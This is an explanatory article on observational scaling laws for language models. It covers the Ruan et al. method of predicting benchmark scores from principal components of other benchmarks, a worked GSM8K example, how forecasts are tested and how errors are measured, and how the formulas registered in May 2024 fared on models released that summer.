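# How well observational scaling laws have predicted language models released since 2024

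## What is an observational scaling law, and what does it predict?

An observational scaling law is a curve that researchers fit across many existing language models to predict a model's score on one test from its scores on other tests. Scaling laws describe how the performance of language models changes as the models get larger. Researchers usually find them by training one kind of model at several sizes and plotting the results. For an observational scaling law, they use models that other people have already trained and released, so they only need to test them.

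Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced the method in May 2024 in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They wanted to predict abilities that other researchers had called "emergent" because they seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. They also wanted to predict scores on agent tests, where a model has to take actions over many rounds, and to estimate how much a prompting technique would help models larger than those they could test. All three uses depend on a curve fitted on weak models still holding for strong ones.

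### Benchmarks, training compute and model families

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of correct answers, so it lies between 0 and 1. The method treats one benchmark as the target, the score to be predicted, and a handful of others as inputs. Ruan and colleagues chose eight inputs:

- MMLU, for general knowledge
- ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande, for commonsense reasoning
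- GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems
- HumanEval, for programming
- TruthfulQA, for truthfulness
- XWinograd, for ability across several languages

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. Developers seldom publish this number, but a simple estimate needs only two facts about the model:

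$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Qwen1.5-72B, released in early 2024, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 72 billion × 3 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. For example, Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B form a family, where "7B" means 7 billion parameters.

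### Predicting a score from compute alone

The older compute scaling law relates a model's error to its training compute by a power law, which becomes a straight line when both quantities are on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log(E_m) \approx \beta_f \log(C_m) + \alpha_f \tag{1}$$

$E_m$ is the error of model $m$, $C_m$ is its training compute, and $\beta_f$ and $\alpha_f$ are the slope and intercept for its family $f$. This works well for the error that training itself minimises. Benchmark scores behave differently, because they level off near 0 for weak models and near 1 for strong ones. Several forecasters therefore replaced the logarithm of the error with the inverse of a sigmoid:

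$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta_f \log(C_m) + \alpha_f \tag{2}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. An input of 0 gives 0.5, an input of 2 gives 0.88, and an input of 4 gives 0.98. As the input rises steadily, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Ruan and colleagues think that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly are the steep middle of such a curve, which looks like a jump when only five models are plotted.

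Equations 1 and 2 are hard to fit because each model family $f$ has its own slope and intercept, and most families contain only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable line. Pooling families does not help much, because models from different families can differ in ability even with the same training compute. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, used about 3.9 × 10²³ training operations and scored 0.31 on MMLU. Llama-2 13B used 1.6 × 10²³, less than half as many, and scored 0.54.

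Compute-based curves are still used for a different purpose, which is to estimate the best accuracy that current practice can reach with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* does this by fitting a sigmoid in the logarithm of pretraining compute to the top of the range of scores. The estimate is possible even if model families differ, because the curve follows only the best of them.

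### Compressing eight benchmarks into three components

Ruan and colleagues replaced compute on the horizontal axis with a measure built from benchmark scores. They started with a table of scores for 77 base models, from 21 families, on eight benchmarks. Base models have been pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions. A separate table covered instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

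Fewer than 1% of the scores were missing (for example, the four Falcon models had no HumanEval score). The procedure first fills each gap with the average score on that benchmark. It then summarises the whole table by its main pattern of variation and replaces the filled-in values with estimates based on that pattern. It repeats this update until the values stop changing, up to 1,000 times.

The summary comes from principal component analysis. Each model is a point in a space with eight axes, one per benchmark. The analysis subtracts the average score on each benchmark, then finds the direction along which the points spread out most. Each later direction is at right angles to the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. A model's position along one of these directions is a capability component, which is a weighted sum of its eight scores. If models that do well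 on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, a few components carry nearly all the information in the table.

The first component, PC-1, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together account for about 97%. The weights below are from the conference version of the paper by Ruan and colleagues.

| Input benchmark | PC-1 | PC-2 | PC-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
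| ARC-C | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| HellaSwag | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| Winogrande | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |
| GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
| XWinograd | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

All the weights in PC-1 are positive, so it works as a general score. PC-2 is high for models that do better at mathematics and code than their commonsense scores would suggest, and PC-3 depends mostly on the HumanEval score. Ruan and colleagues call PC-2 reasoning and PC-3 programming, but these names are interpretations of the weights.

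Ruan and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found similar concentration. Ilić explained 85% of the variation on two leaderboards with a single factor, and Burnell and colleagues explained 82% on another with three. Still, the 80% figure partly reflects the choice of models, which range from Pythia 70M to Falcon 180B. When a table mixes very weak and very strong models, most of the variation is bound to be between weak and strong. Among models of similar strength, the other components would probably explain a larger share.

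Scores on HellaSwag and Winogrande level off quickly among large models, while small models score little better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K. Because PC-1 combines all of these benchmarks, it separates models across about five orders of magnitude in compute.

In symbols, with $B_{i,m}$ for the result of model $m$ on input benchmark $i$, the assumption behind this step is

$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S_m \tag{5}$$

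$S_m$ is the list of component values for model $m$, three in practice, and $\gamma_i$ is the list of benchmark $i$'s weights in those components. The product $\gamma_i^{\top} S_m$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Because the component directions are at right angles and have unit length, the same weights can be used to calculate $S_m$ directly from a model's benchmark scores.

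### The two links: compute to component, component to target

Two further equations connect the components to everything else. One runs from training compute to the components:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log(C_m) + \nu_f \tag{4}$$

The other runs from the components to the target benchmark:

$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha \tag{3}$$

In equation 4, $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are the slope and starting level of family $f$, with one entry for each component. In equation 3, $E_m$ is now the error on the target benchmark, $\beta$ holds one weight per component, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The method depends on $\beta$ and $\alpha$ being the same for every family, which is why they have no subscript $f$. Families may convert compute into ability at very different rates, but equation 3 predicts the same target score for any two models with the same components, regardless of who trained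 them or how much compute they used.

The relationship between compute and PC-1 differs a great deal between model families. Within each of the twelve families that Ruan and colleagues plotted, PC-1 rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slopes vary. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.52 to PC-1 for Llama-2, 0.43 for Qwen1.5 and only 0.13 for OPT, an older Meta family. At 8.4 × 10²² operations, the compute of Llama-2 7B, the lines give a PC-1 of about 0.08 for Llama-2, 0.31 for Qwen1.5 and −0.16 for OPT. The OPT value is a slight extrapolation, because the largest OPT model in the table, with 66 billion parameters, used a little less compute than that. Microsoft's Phi models are more extreme. Phi-2 scored 0.58 on MMLU, above Llama-2 13B, with about a seventh of the compute, although the estimate for Phi-2 leaves out the compute used to generate its synthetic training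 data.

The link from components to target is an assumption. It can fail if the target depends on a skill that none of the input benchmarks measures. Ruan and colleagues suspected this had happened in one of their own tests, transliterating text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the curve fitted to weak models did not match the trend among strong ones. The link can also fail if a new training recipe changes the relation between inputs and target, so that two models with equal components no longer have equal target scores. The predictions registered in May 2024 are meant to test whether this happens with models released after the fit.

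For the actual fit, Ruan and colleagues generalised equation 3 slightly:

$$E_m \approx h\,\sigma(\beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha) \tag{6}$$

The extra number $h$ allows for tests on which even a very weak model gets some answers right. It caps the error at $h$, so accuracy cannot fall below $1-h$. They restricted $h$ to between 0.8 and 1.0, and most of their fits gave $h = 1$, which makes equation 6 the same as equation 3. They wrote the theory in terms of error but fitted accuracy, $Y = 1 - E$, which only reverses the signs of the weights.

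A fitted law has only five free numbers: three component weights, a constant and $h$. For most targets, they estimated these from the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, and held back the other 30, all stronger or larger, to test the predictions. They also calculated the components from only those 47 models, so that no information about the held-back models could affect the fit.

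### Expressing ability as Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs

The weighted sum inside the sigmoid, $P_m = \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$, is enough for prediction, but a value of 1.4 means nothing to a reader. Ruan and colleagues therefore translated it into compute. Within a single family equation 4 makes $P_m$ a straight line in $\log(C_m)$, with some slope $w_f$ and intercept $b_f$. They took Llama-2 as the reference family, fitted that line to its three models, and then read it backwards for every other model:

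$$\log(\bar{C}_{m}) = \frac{P_m - b}{w}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the Llama-2 slope and intercept. The result, $\bar{C}_m$, is the compute that a Llama-2 model would have needed to match model $m$ on this target. It is a measure of ability in familiar units and says nothing about what the model's developer spent. A model from an efficient family can have a Llama-2-equivalent figure far above its real compute.

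The figure also depends on the target, since each target has its own $\beta$. The same model can be equivalent to more Llama-2 compute on one task than on another.

### A worked example: Qwen1.5-72B on GSM8K

The paper's first version printed the fitted formulas for eleven targets, so that anyone could later apply them to new models:

- four tasks from BIG-Bench that earlier work had labelled emergent (unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones)
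- the agent benchmarks AgentBench and AgentBoard
- GSM8K under three ways of prompting
- BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, under two

One of the GSM8K formulas is for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains eight worked examples that show the reasoning before the answer. Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K from this formula's inputs so that it would not predict GSM8K from itself. Its components come from the remaining seven benchmarks, so the weights in the earlier table do not apply. Combining the components with their regression weights gives one weight per benchmark, and calculating the prediction then takes only multiplication and addition.

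| Input benchmark | Qwen1.5-72B score | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.7720 | 5.03 | 3.883 |
| ARC-C | 0.6587 | 2.04 | 1.344 |
| HellaSwag | 0.8599 | −0.10 | −0.086 |
| Winogrande | 0.8303 | 0.96 | 0.797 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.5961 | 1.75 | 1.043 |
| XWinograd | 0.8258 | −2.39 | −1.974 |
| HumanEval | 0.4512 | 2.58 | 1.164 |
| Constant | | | −4.770 |
| Sum | | | 1.40 |

For this target, $h$ is 1, so the formula predicts that Qwen1.5-72B will solve $\sigma(1.40)$, or about 80%, of the problems.

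A separate published test of the same base model with chain-of-thought prompting gave 77.6%, so the residual (the actual score minus the predicted one) is about −2.6 percentage points. Two test set-ups can easily differ by that much because of their prompts and marking rules, so the gap is not evidence against the formula. The prediction was also difficult, because Qwen1.5-72B used about 15 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, although three smaller models in the same family (0.5B, 1.8B and 4B) were below the compute limit. However, this does not test the formula on a later model, because Ruan et al.'s table already included Qwen1.5-72B.

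The other form of the registered formula, $2.04\log_{10}(\bar{C}) - 5.53$, gives the same result in Llama-2 units, with compute measured in units of 10²¹ operations. Setting it equal to 1.40 gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice the 1.3 × 10²⁴ that Qwen1.5-72B used. The conversion should roughly recover the real compute of Llama-2 models, because they are the reference family. The scores of Llama-2 70B give 8.2 × 10²³, close to its real 8.4 × 10²³.

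From the same seven scores, the formula for GSM8K without worked reasoning predicts an accuracy of only 0.23 and a Llama-2 equivalent of about 1.9 × 10²⁴. For a model of this strength, chain-of-thought prompting is therefore predicted to raise accuracy from 0.23 to 0.80. The chain-of-thought formula predicts only 0.16 for Llama-2 7B, so most of the predicted gain appears somewhere between the two models.

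The individual weights are less trustworthy than the total. XWinograd has a weight of −2.39 here, although improving in other languages should not make a model worse at arithmetic. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the same benchmark has a weight of +34.27. Scores on the input benchmarks rise and fall together, so a regression can give them implausible weights and still predict well, as long as new models keep the same pattern of strengths. If a model broke that pattern, for example by being far better at code than its general knowledge would suggest, any wrong weights would lead to prediction errors.

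### Why the law cannot by itself forecast an unreleased model

Every prediction in the example was calculated from seven scores already measured on Qwen1.5-72B. The formula needs such scores as inputs, so it cannot predict how capable next year's models will be. It can save the expense of running an agent test on a new model, and it can show which results are surprising given a model's other scores.

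Equation 4 could get round this only if a developer trained a larger member of an existing family with the same recipe. One could then extend the family's line to the planned compute, read off the components, and put them into equation 3. But $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ belong to one recipe, and developers change their recipes with nearly every generation. For example, Meta trained Llama-3 8B with 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a little less than Llama-2 70B. It scored slightly lower on MMLU (0.66 against 0.70) and much higher on HumanEval (0.38 against 0.30), so Llama-2's line would have given the wrong level and the wrong mix of abilities. Nobody can estimate a new family's line until a few of its members exist.

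Forecasting an unreleased model's performance therefore also requires forecasting its input scores or components. Later researchers did this by extending trends over time or compute. Errors can come from these predicted inputs or from the relation between inputs and target, so the relation may still be sound when a forecast is wrong.

Ruan and colleagues noted further limits. They tested the method mostly with few-shot prompts (a handful of solved examples before the question), basic techniques such as chain-of-thought, and simple agent software, and left fine-tuning and heavier computation at answering time to future work. They assumed that every model in a family converts compute into ability in the same way. They also did not account for contamination, where benchmark questions leak into the training text. Contamination of the benchmarks used as inputs would make the predicted score too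 high, while contamination of the target benchmark would inflate the model's actual score relative to the forecast.

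## When does a forecast count as tested, and when is it within error?

A correct prediction is stronger evidence if the forecasters could not have known the answer when they chose their method. The close agreement for Qwen1.5-72B is therefore weak evidence, because Ruan and colleagues already had the model in their table. The size of a miss also has to be judged against the noise in benchmark scores, since two tests of the same model seldom agree exactly.

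### Kinds of test, from weakest to strongest

| Test | Models in the fit | Models in the test | Known when forecasters fixed the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdout | A random share of existing models | The rest | Everything |
| Weak-to-strong holdout | 47 models up to 8.4 × 10²² operations | 30 stronger or larger models | Everything |
| Backtest by release date | Older models | Newer models that already exist | Everything |
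| Registered prediction | Models available in May 2024 | 20 models released by 1 September 2024 | Nothing about the test models |
| Dated forecast | Models available in early 2025 | The best models of January 2026 | Nothing, not even their input scores |

A random holdout detects overfitting, where a curve fits the quirks of particular models instead of the general pattern. It detects little else, because a random split leaves closely related models on both sides. For example, Qwen1.5-14B might be in the test set while Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen1.5-32B, which share its developer and recipe, are in the fit. Success on such a test gives no reason to trust the curve for stronger models or new recipes.

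A weak-to-strong holdout is harder, since the curve must predict models stronger than any used to fit it. If an ability appeared without warning above the cutoff, the forecast would miss it. The difficulty depends on where researchers put the cutoff. On arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered it to a quarter of the usual value, because many models below the usual cutoff already had near-perfect scores, which made the prediction trivial. On the agent benchmarks, they lacked compute figures for closed models, so they held out the top 10% by score. The test models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard.

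Researchers who can see the test scores can choose settings that make their forecasts look more accurate. Ruan and colleagues used three capability components partly because three gave the best results in most of their experiments. They also tried other numbers of components and moved the cutoff so that the test set ranged from 60% of the models to 5%. These checks make a lucky choice less likely but don't remove the problem. All the models in that test date from before May 2024.

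A backtest by release date includes models with newer training recipes in the test. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) sorted 38 models by date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method on the oldest group and tested it on the next, then fitted on the two oldest and tested on the third, and so on. At each step they recalculated PC-1 from only the models available by then. They used the same results to choose among six methods, and because the errors were noisy, the lowest one probably understates how far that method would miss on new models. Some of the test windows were only two months long, so the errors are a poor guide to the accuracy of a forecast made a year ahead.

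*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* also backtests by date. It divides models into four periods, one up to June 2024 and one for each of the next three quarters, then fits a boundary on each period and tests it on the next. Each forecast reaches only a few months ahead, but this gives three separate tests of whether the boundary moved.

Registering a prediction prevents anyone from tuning the formula to the test models, deliberately or otherwise, but the forecasters still decide which new models to collect and how to test them. The formulas that Ruan and colleagues registered take a new model's own scores as inputs, so testing them shows only whether those scores predict the target score, not when a given level of ability will arrive. Such a test also can't distinguish a real gain from contamination of the target benchmark.

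A dated forecast also has to get the timing right. Pimpale and colleagues predicted a general ability rating for a future date, then converted that rating into a benchmark score. A correct forecast is strong evidence because it was made before the models existed. But it is only one result per benchmark, and errors in the two steps can cancel out, for example if ability rises faster than predicted but the benchmark score is lower than expected for that ability. If the forecast is wrong, the rating and the score have to be checked separately to find out which step failed.

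This order is only a rough one. A backtest in which all the new models are small can be easier than a weak-to-strong holdout.

### Later models and models beyond the range

A model can be newer than every model used to fit a curve and still fall within the curve's compute range. If the curve was fitted to models trained with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, a model trained a year later with 10²³ operations tests whether the curve has shifted over time. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations also tests whether the curve holds beyond the range of its data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tests only where the compute ranges of older and newer models overlap, so its results concern drift over time and do not support extrapolation to larger models.

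For an observational scaling law, the relevant range is that of the input scores. Among the models that Ruan and colleagues list at or below their usual compute cutoff, Phi-2 has the highest MMLU score, 0.58. Llama-3 8B scored 0.66, so it is outside that range despite its modest size.

Extrapolation is risky because a sigmoid fitted to weak models has little data on its steep part. The chain-of-thought formula for GSM8K has a slope of 2.04 for each tenfold increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute. If the true slope were 10% lower and the fitted and true curves agreed at the cutoff, they would differ by about half a point at a tenth of the cutoff compute, too little to detect, but by about 5 points (61% against 56%) at ten times the cutoff compute.

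### Measuring the error

A positive residual means a model did better than forecast. A model that scores 60% against a forecast of 52% has a residual of +8 points. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses the same sign convention, but it predicts capability boundaries that 98% of models should fall at or below, so most of its residuals are negative by design.

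The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared residuals:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(Y_m - \hat{Y}_m)^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

$Y_m$ is the actual score of model $m$, $\hat{Y}_m$ is the prediction and $M$ is the number of test models. Ruan and colleagues report MSE with scores between 0 and 1. They avoided $R^2$, the share of variation that a curve explains, because it depends on the spread of the test scores, which is uncertain in a small test set. Pimpale and colleagues report RMSE, which is easier to read because it is in the same units as the score.

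| MSE | RMSE | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 3 points |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 7 points |
| 0.010 | 0.100 | 10 points |
| 0.020 | 0.141 | 14 points |

RMSE squares each error, which removes the sign and gives large misses extra weight. Ten forecasts that are all 7 points too low have an RMSE of 7 points. Ten forecasts of which nine are exact and one is wrong by 22 points have about the same RMSE. A reader needs the individual residuals, or at least their average, to distinguish a curve that is consistently too low from one with a single bad miss.

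Coverage error, which applies to capability boundaries, is the share of new models at or below the boundary minus the intended share of 0.98. If 100 new models fall in some range of compute and 10 of them exceed the boundary, the share is 0.90 and the coverage error is −0.08. The error can range from −0.98 to +0.02.

Coverage error cannot be converted into points because it measures how many models exceed a boundary, not by how much. It is also noisy in small groups. If the boundary is exactly right, one of 50 new models should exceed it on average, but three or more will do so about 8% of the time. That calculation assumes the models are independent, but many are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. In the period up to June 2024, 167 of the models were built on Llama-3 8B.

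### How much of a miss is noise?

Even a perfect forecasting method would miss by a few points, because a test with a limited number of questions measures ability imprecisely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. For a test marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is then

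$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, a model's benchmark score will be within 1.96 standard errors of its true ability on the pool of questions the benchmark samples. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error at 50% | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 points | ±7.7 points |
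| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 points | ±7.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 0.7 points | ±1.4 points |

The error shrinks as the score approaches 0 or 100%. At 80%, it is 2.8 points on GPQA Diamond.

Part of this error comes from the choice of questions and part from randomness in the model's answers. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller attributes a third of the variance to the questions and two thirds to the answers. On that assumption, if one model answered the same 198 questions twice, each score would vary by about 2.9 points. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise from the answers. Forecasters fit their curves to scores on the same questions they later use for testing, so the noise floor for a GPQA Diamond forecast is probably between 2.9 and 3.6 points.

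The standard error formula understates the error when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34. The formula also fails on very small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated benchmarks with between 3 and 100 questions and found that the usual 95% intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, they contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all 15 problems of the AIME mathematics competition correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, whereas the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for such cases, runs from about 80% to 100%.

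Noise in the inputs also adds error to the forecast. HumanEval has a weight of 2.58 in the chain-of-thought formula for GSM8K, so a change of one standard error in the HumanEval score shifts the forecast by about 2.5 points when the predicted score is near 50%.

Scores also depend on the prompt and test software, and adding more questions would not remove those differences. Ruan and colleagues used standard software for open models, but they took most GPT-4 and Claude 2 scores from the developers' own documents because closed models do not provide the answer probabilities that the software needs. If a different prompt raised a model's MMLU score by 3 points, the same GSM8K forecast would rise by nearly 4 points around the middle of the curve. Agent tests are far more sensitive to the setup. With a simple set of tools, Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude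 3.5 Sonnet, while the best public system known to use the same model scored 62.2%.

*evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for statistics on model comparisons, similarly notes that a 2-point gap between models on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. A 2-point residual on such a test is therefore almost no evidence for or against a scaling law.

### Intervals for a curve and intervals for one model

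A confidence interval for a curve describes how uncertain the average is, and it narrows as researchers add more models to the fit. A prediction interval describes where one new model is likely to score, so it also includes the scatter of individual models around the curve, which does not shrink with more data.

The simplest case, estimating an average from $n$ models whose scores have a spread of $s$ around it, shows the difference:

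$$\text{average: } \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{one new model: } \pm 1.96\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

With 47 models and a spread of 7 points, the confidence interval for the average is ±2 points and the prediction interval for one new model is ±14. A new model that scored 8 points above the forecast would be far outside the confidence interval but well within the prediction interval. Fitting a slope widens both intervals, particularly beyond the range of the data. Both assume that new models follow the same curve as the old ones, so neither allows for a change in training methods.

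The published intervals are of limited use for judging later models. Ruan and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for some of their fits and reported that the observed scores fell inside them, but they registered the formulas without intervals. Pimpale and colleagues refitted their curves to 10,000 resampled versions of the data and gave 95% intervals for dates. Their interval for when the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified ran from October 2025 to September 2027. That interval mostly reflects uncertainty in the fitted curves, and it does not give a range of scores for January 2026.

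### The rule for "within error"

A forecast is within error if the actual score lies inside its stated prediction interval. If it has no interval, the score must lie within one RMSE of the forecast, as measured in the method's own backtest. For the formulas registered in May 2024, the error on the weak-to-strong holdout for the same task replaces the backtest RMSE. Capability boundaries do not predict a single model's score, so coverage error is the right measure for them.

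The backtest RMSE already includes the noise in the benchmarks used for the backtest, so there is no need to add a standard error. It may still be too large or too small for a different benchmark. The method Pimpale and colleagues used for their agent forecasts had an RMSE of about 9.5 points, but they measured it on question-answering and instruction-following tests, mostly over short periods.

One RMSE is a strict limit for a single model. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about a third of a sound method's forecasts will miss by more than that, so one miss is weak evidence against the method. Several misses in the same direction are much stronger evidence. The rule is also more lenient towards less accurate methods, because their RMSE is larger. One of the six methods that Pimpale and colleagues tested had an RMSE of almost 20 points, so its forecast could be 19 points out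 and still count as within error.

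## How did the predictions registered in May 2024 fare on the models released that summer?

The registered formulas held up fairly well. On the seven targets that Ruan and colleagues scored again, the formulas typically missed by 5 to 11 points, and curves based on training compute missed by about two to three times as much. On five of the seven, though, the formulas missed by more than they had on the models held out in May.

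When Ruan and colleagues published the formulas, they promised to test them, without refitting, on models developed after May 2024, and to add the results to the paper after four months. They added the results on 25 September 2024.

### The 20 new models

The new set has 20 base models from eight families, collected up to 1 September 2024. The families include Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2, Google's Gemma 2, DeepSeek-V2, Yi-1.5 and Jamba. The best-known models, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2-72B, were among the most capable open models of that summer.

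Llama 3 8B and 70B do not count as new because they were already in the May table, among the 30 models held out from the fit. Qwen 2.5 came out later in September, after the collection had closed.

A few of the models counted as new were older than the formulas. The Jamba paper that Ruan and colleagues cite dates from March 2024, and the DeepSeek-V2 paper from early May. Neither family was in the May data used for the fit, but the forecasters could have known something about them. For those models, the test is closer to an ordinary holdout.

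Llama-3.1-405B is the model furthest outside the range of the original data. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 was, its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than 400 times the compute cutoff used for most of the fits, and about six times the compute of Llama-3 70B, the largest training run in the May table.

Not every new model appears on every task. In the conference version of the paper, the plot keys list Qwen2 for GSM8K but not for the four BIG-Bench plots, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 for the BIG-Bench plots but not for GSM8K. So only the GSM8K formulas seem to have been tested on Qwen2, and each result probably rests on slightly fewer than 20 new models.

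### What the formulas forecast

Four of the seven targets are the BIG-Bench tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, with two solved examples shown before each question. The other three are GSM8K with plain prompting, with chain-of-thought prompting, and with self-consistency, which samples five chains of thought with some randomness and combines their final answers into one.

The table gives each formula's forecast at three levels of Llama-2-equivalent compute. The first level is the cutoff used to fit the formula, which for the two arithmetic tasks is a quarter of the usual value.

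| Target | Forecast at the cutoff | Forecast at 10²⁴ | Forecast at 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 9% | 47% | 87% |
| Persian question answering | 2% | 19% | 70% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 18% | 90% | 99% |
| GSM8K, plain | 6% | 18% | 40% |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 17% | 64% | 93% |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 18% | 70% | 95% |

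The Persian formula makes the riskiest forecast. It was fitted to models that scored barely above zero, yet it predicts when stronger models will reach 70%. The subtraction formula makes the safest forecast, because its curve climbs from 10% to 90% over a sixfold increase in compute and predicts near-perfect scores after that.

Because Llama-2 equivalents differ between targets, two rows of the table do not describe the same model.

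### The errors, task by task

Ruan and colleagues printed a mean squared error (MSE) in each plot. The table lists these errors and their square roots (RMSE, in points). The last column comes from a separate check in the same paper, which applied the same formulas to only the original held-out models.

| Target | MSE, components | RMSE, components | MSE, compute | RMSE, compute | RMSE, components, May holdout only |
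|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 0.0040 | 6.3 | 0.013 | 11.4 | 5.1 |
| Persian question answering | 0.0032 | 5.7 | 0.021 | 14.5 | 3.9 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 0.013 | 11.4 | 0.063 | 25.1 | 13.0 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 0.0099 | 9.9 | 0.12 | 34.6 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K, plain | 0.0026 | 5.1 | 0.0089 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 0.0060 | 7.7 | 0.045 | 21.2 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 0.0064 | 8.0 | 0.046 | 21.4 | 7.5 |

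The component formulas predicted all seven targets more accurately than the compute curves did. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the keys to the compute plots omit Qwen2 and Jamba, presumably because their training compute was unknown. But on most tasks the gap is too wide for a few missing models to explain. On two-digit multiplication, the compute curve misses by 35 points, which makes it nearly useless.

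The formulas for the word unscrambling and Persian tasks were both fitted on weak models and extrapolated a long way, and both missed by about 6 points. That is a good result for Persian, because nearly all the scores used in the fit were at the bottom of the scale and the curve rises to 70%.

The errors on the two arithmetic tasks are larger, at 10 to 11 points, but smaller than on the May holdout. This improvement is weak evidence for the formulas, because strong new models should score near 100% on both tasks, which makes a forecast of 100% easy to get right. The remaining error could come from very few bad misses, since a single miss of 51 points among 20 forecasts would be enough to produce the MSE for subtraction.

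The subtraction formula is also very sensitive to its inputs. HumanEval has a weight of 20.39, so in the steep part of the curve, a change of one standard error in a model's HumanEval score (about 4 points) shifts the forecast by about 19 points. The number of components matters as much. The formula missed the May holdout by 13 points with three components, 60 with two, and 22 with four. Ruan and colleagues chose three before they scored the new models, and the error did not jump afterwards, which is some evidence that they had not simply tuned the number to the 2023 and early 2024 models.

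**GSM8K.** The forecast for plain prompting is the clearest disappointment, even though its error is the smallest of the seven. That error almost doubled, from 2.7 points to 5.1, on a task where the formula forecasts a score of only 18% at 10²⁴ Llama-2-equivalent operations. With 1,319 test problems, sampling noise explains only about one point of that. Ruan and colleagues call this forecast "a bit off", though in line with the general trend. The forecasts for chain of thought and self-consistency have larger errors in points, but those errors barely grew.

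### Which models does the printed error cover?

The plots distinguish the old held-out models from the new ones, but each plot has only one test error, and Ruan and colleagues do not say whether it covers the new models alone or both groups. It probably covers both, but the evidence is weak. The compute-based error for word unscrambling is 0.013 before and after the new models were added, and an unchanged error is more likely if the two test sets share many models.

 

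If so, the errors in the table understate how far the formulas missed on the new models, because the old ones dilute them. The old models can be taken out again. For plain GSM8K, with 30 old models and about 20 new ones, the arithmetic is

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{50 \times 0.0026 - 30 \times 0.00073}{20} \approx 0.0054$$

which is an RMSE of about 7.4 points, nearly three times the May figure. The same calculation gives about 9 points for chain of thought and self-consistency, and 7 to 8 points for word unscrambling and Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks it gives less than 10 points, although rounding in the printed figures makes those estimates very loose.

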